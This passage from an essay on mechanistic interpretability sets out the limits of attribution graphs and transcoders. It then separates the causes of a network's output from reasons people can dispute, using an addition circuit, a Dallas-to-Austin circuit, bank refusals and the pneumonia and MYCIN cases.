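The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what happens in the model. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped the transcoder into a small 18-layer model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They left out prompts where the original was very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

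For a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the features miss. The corrected version's output exactly matches the model's, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of links. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but often leaves hundreds of points and tens of thousands of links.

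In 2026, McCoy and colleagues still described the mechanisms behind networks' behaviour as poorly understood. They noted that a sum of features doesn't record who did what to whom unless each word has a separate feature for each role, so their method, DISCOVER, includes roles.

### Causes and reasons

Suppose Ann gives Bill a low mark. She may have done it because she was tired or because he left out the last question. Either could be the cause, but only the missing answer is a reason that could justify the mark. Bill can dispute that reason by showing that he wrote the answer on the back of the page.

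Critics of neural networks want explanations that people can dispute, whereas mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the causes of a network's behaviour. Millière and Buckner define a circuit as the part of a network that is causally responsible for a behaviour, and a part can cause a behaviour without justifying it.

The model's account of carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, but it isn't what caused the model's answer. The circuit caused it, by combining an estimate of the sum with the correct last digit. This can also justify the answer. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit must be correct. Unlike the school method, the circuit also suggests where the model would fail, which is on sums where its estimate is further off.

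The Dallas circuit needs no such work, since a person would cite the same facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A circuit can therefore be used to give reasons when its features represent things relevant to the question and somebody could defend the steps between them. If a bank found that a feature for unpaid bills had led to a refusal, the customer could show a receipt to prove that the bills were paid. If it found a feature for living in a poor district, the customer could call the decision unfair. If the refusal depended on a feature that nobody can label, or on a large correction term, the customer would know what caused it but would have no stated reason to dispute.

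Some reasons can't be found in either a symbolic system or a neural network. A perfect circuit diagram of the pneumonia network would presumably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, just as the readable rule did, and the doctors would still have had to work out why. The advantage of symbolic systems is that they can report what caused a conclusion. A program like MYCIN can print the rules it used on request, whereas tracing a language model takes a second network with millions of features, and researchers still don't get a satisfying account for about three prompts in four.
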